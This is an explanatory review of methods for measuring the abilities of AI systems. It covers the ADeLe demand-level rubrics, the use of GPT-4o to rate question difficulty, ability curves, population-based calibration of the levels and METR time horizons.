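Zhou and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, define difficulty with written descriptions instead of a formula. They posted their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Of its 18 scales, eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, are for things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume is based on how long a competent person would need to answer it. They separately record how hard the answer is to guess.

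Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 roughly match elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The list of abilities draws on research into animals and AI as well as people. Unlike the scorecards based on the CHC model, it leaves out working memory and processing speed, which the researchers consider uninformative about AI systems.

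Zhou and colleagues give the example of a logic question with four premises: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The test-taker has to say what follows about A and E. Nothing follows, but seeing this requires combining the premises and resisting a conclusion that only sounds plausible. They suggest level 4 for logical reasoning. The question gets level 0 for understanding other minds because it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs or feelings.

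To rate thousands of questions, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It received one rubric and one question at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. It gave these ratings to a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
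| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Forming new concepts, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. The researchers then measured agreement with GPT-4o using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random ratings. The index averaged 0.86, which is good by the usual standard but still allows sizeable differences. Random ratings on six levels have a variance of about 2.9, so an index of 0.86 leaves a variance of about 0.4, which is what two raters produce if they typically differ by about 0.9 levels.

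GPT-4o rated the questions and also took the test, so it might have rated questions as demanding because it couldn't answer them. If so, its disagreements with the human raters should correlate with its wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues report an average correlation of only −0.06, though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales. They also repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, whose agreement with people was 0.83 and 0.74, respectively. These ratings predicted success almost as well as GPT-4o's. The choice of AI rater therefore matters little, although systems trained on similar text could share the same mistaken ideas about what is difficult.

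### From answers to abilities

The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave the questions to 15 language models. They plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of each scale. A question counts towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. The medical question therefore counts towards applied sciences, where it is at level 5. It does not count towards natural sciences, where it is at level 4, because a system might fail it for lack of medical knowledge.

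The researchers fitted a curve to these success rates:

$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}$$

Here $k$ is the steepness of the curve and $a$ is the system's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it should pass more than half of the questions at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5.

An ability of this kind is more stable than a percentage score. Llama correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions in this analysis. If the tester included each of the hardest questions 500 times, that figure would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike a score on a scale fitted to many systems, the estimate also uses only one system's answers, so testing other systems can't change it.

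The method is less reliable for strong systems. To make the curve come down, the researchers assumed that every system would fail completely at level 20, and gave this assumed result half of the total weight in the fit. This has little effect on a system that fails most questions at level 5, but if a system passes most of them, its estimated ability depends heavily on the assumption. OpenAI's o1, the best system in the study, answered 84% of all the questions correctly, and the leading systems of late 2026 are much stronger. Although the scale has no upper limit, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few questions at level 5 or above, and propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

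The results suggest that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities in language models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, even when they were fairly small. If both depended on a single ability, size and reasoning training should have raised the same scores.

### Predicting unseen questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each language model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen question the model got right as more likely to succeed than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares the full set of ratings with three alternatives:

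| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only atypicality, volume and ease of guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The question's text, read by a language model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The full set of ratings predicts performance on unfamiliar questions best, which is strong evidence that the ratings capture something about what makes questions hard for language models. But three features that aren't abilities achieve a good part of this accuracy by themselves, and on new benchmarks the full set is only 0.05 better than asking GPT-4o how difficult a question is.

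The trained programs would predict just as well if the levels were poorly spaced. If level 4 were hardly harder than level 3, for example, a program would learn this from the results. A formula that needs no training is a better check on the levels. It combines the differences between a system's abilities and a question's demands with how easy the answer is to guess. It reached 0.76, which suggests that the levels themselves are informative. However, its estimated chances of success were off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for the trained programs on familiar tasks.

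Other researchers have adopted the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for whole benchmarks. For this use, the ratings must be informative about AI systems, but they don't have to mean the same thing for people.

### Levels tied to the world's population

Zhou and colleagues intended the levels to describe people too. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level $l$ if a random group of $10^l$ people would have a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. About three people in 100 could therefore answer a level 2 question, and about three in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. They meant the rubrics to follow this rule but didn't test it on people.

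Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to find out how many people would succeed at each level. Their formula is

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and $B$ is the base, the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. With $B = 10$, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. The paper also uses a version with an offset, $L = \log_B(\sqrt{B}/p)$, which puts the same question at level 2.5. The offset version closely matches Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb. The levels given below use the version without it.

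Nobody has given a test to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate the result. They took questions with known human success rates from five sources, including PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers gave a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the students. They asked it to estimate what percentage of all people alive in 2025 would succeed, taking into account age, health, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school. An answer of 10% would put the question at level 1.

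The researchers checked such estimates against success rates they already knew. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the older test-takers, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. The estimates correlated with the true rates at .92 to .98 on ICAR, a free reasoning test, but at only .53 to .71 on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

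Without any AI, a subgroup's own success rates already correlated with the overall rates at .95 on ICAR and .83 on TIMSS, so the high correlations with AI are less impressive than they look. The language models did reduce the average error on ICAR, from about 7 percentage points to between 3 and 4. On TIMSS, all five lowered the correlation, and only two reduced the average error, by less than one percentage point.

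The TIMSS results also varied by country. The average correlation was about .59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but about .02 in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues reply that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, not at random. But most of the world's population lives outside the English-speaking countries where the estimates worked best, so even a predictable failure is a serious problem for a world estimate.

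There are no true values to check the world estimates against, and the language models disagreed widely. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's world estimates differed from the students' actual success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, while those of the other four systems differed by 43 to 45. If 60% of students pass a question, an estimate 9 points lower is 51%, which gives a level of 0.3, and an estimate 44 points lower is 16%, which gives a level of 0.8.

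### Unequal steps

Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated difficulty of the questions with their levels in the rubrics. If each level divided the share of successful people by ten, as intended, every scale would have a base of 10. The estimated bases are very different:

| Scale | Base | Fall in success from level 2 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 300-fold |
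| Knowledge | 5 | about 26-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 (about 1 in the paper's text) | about 2.6-fold |

If a system has an ability of 4 in both knowledge and comprehension, far fewer people could match its knowledge than its comprehension, even though the equal scores may make it look balanced. Romero and colleagues recommend correcting for the scales' different bases before comparing them, and moving some of the levels in future rubrics.

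The bases are rough estimates because each comes from a straight line fitted to at most five averages. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions at higher levels seemed easier. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4.

The format of the human tests may also have affected the bases. On a multiple-choice question with four options, about a quarter of people would succeed by guessing, which keeps the level at about 0.6 or below however demanding the question is. The ICAR and UK Biobank questions are all multiple-choice, so guessing could make a scale look flatter than it is unless the estimates allow for it. Time limits could make the volume scale look steeper than it is. UK Biobank participants had two minutes for 13 questions, so they probably missed more of the long questions than they would have without a time limit.

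The highest levels are almost impossible to check by testing people. At level 5, one person in 100,000 would succeed. The largest ICAR sample had about 145,000 people, so only one or two of them would be expected to solve such a question without guessing.

### Hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's demand by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of attempts. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes. As with ADeLe, the score is the point where a curve linking success to demand crosses 50%. Working time is easier to understand than a level on a rubric, and METR can measure it by timing people. But those people are mostly software engineers and other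 specialists, so the horizon doesn't place a system among people in general, which Romero and colleagues count as a weakness. Working time also doesn't explain why a task is hard. An hour of routine data entry and an hour of finding a subtle programming error would have similar ADeLe levels for volume but very different ones for reasoning.

### Whether a level means the same for people and AI

People wrote the rubrics, and the levels reflect what people find difficult. A person learns graduate-level law after many years of education, but a language model may learn it in the same training run as primary-school science, and may do worse on an obscure local custom than on either. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated one question, about how to notify the defendants in an American lawsuit, at level 5 for knowledge of social sciences, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. One right answer among nine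 options proves little, but it illustrates how a question can be very demanding for people and still within reach of a fairly old AI system.

Zhou and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose scales people can understand, and that others can extend the list. They also say that a rubric gains support if its levels predict success, so human raters are not the final authority. By that standard, most of the scales work for language models. Among questions where a given scale had the highest demand, models failed more often at higher levels on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, and the link was also weak for understanding other minds, everyday knowledge and knowledge of social sciences. The researchers attribute this to benchmarks that contain few demanding questions of these kinds.

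Romero and colleagues defend using one scale for people and language models by citing earlier research in which both made more mistakes as tasks such as addition and anagrams got harder. This supports a shared order of difficulty on simple tasks, but a shared scale requires closer agreement. In the studies that compared question difficulties directly, the correlations between people and language models were mostly modest.

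They also respond to the objection that it is circular to define a scale by human performance and then measure people on it. They point out that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure feet and everything else. The first metre was likewise defined by the size of the Earth, and the choice of object didn't matter much. The comparison is fair for the choice of unit. If the world estimates were wrong by the same factor for every question, the error would be as harmless as making the metre slightly too short. But if the estimates are further off for school knowledge than for attention, the bases will be wrong too, and the correction meant to make the scales comparable will distort them.

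Researchers could test the shared scale by giving the same rated questions to people. All 15 test-takers in Zhou and colleagues' study were language models, and Romero and colleagues used human success rates to adjust the levels, not to compare people and AI systems of equal ability. Nobody could answer all 16,108 questions, but each person could answer a few dozen, with some questions common to everyone, as in Koch and colleagues' study of matrix puzzles. The researchers could then check whether people and language models with the same estimated ability on a scale pass the same questions at each level. This would test measurement invariance. Because the rubrics fix the levels beforehand, it would require many answers from each language model but, unlike the usual tests, not a large sample of unrelated models.
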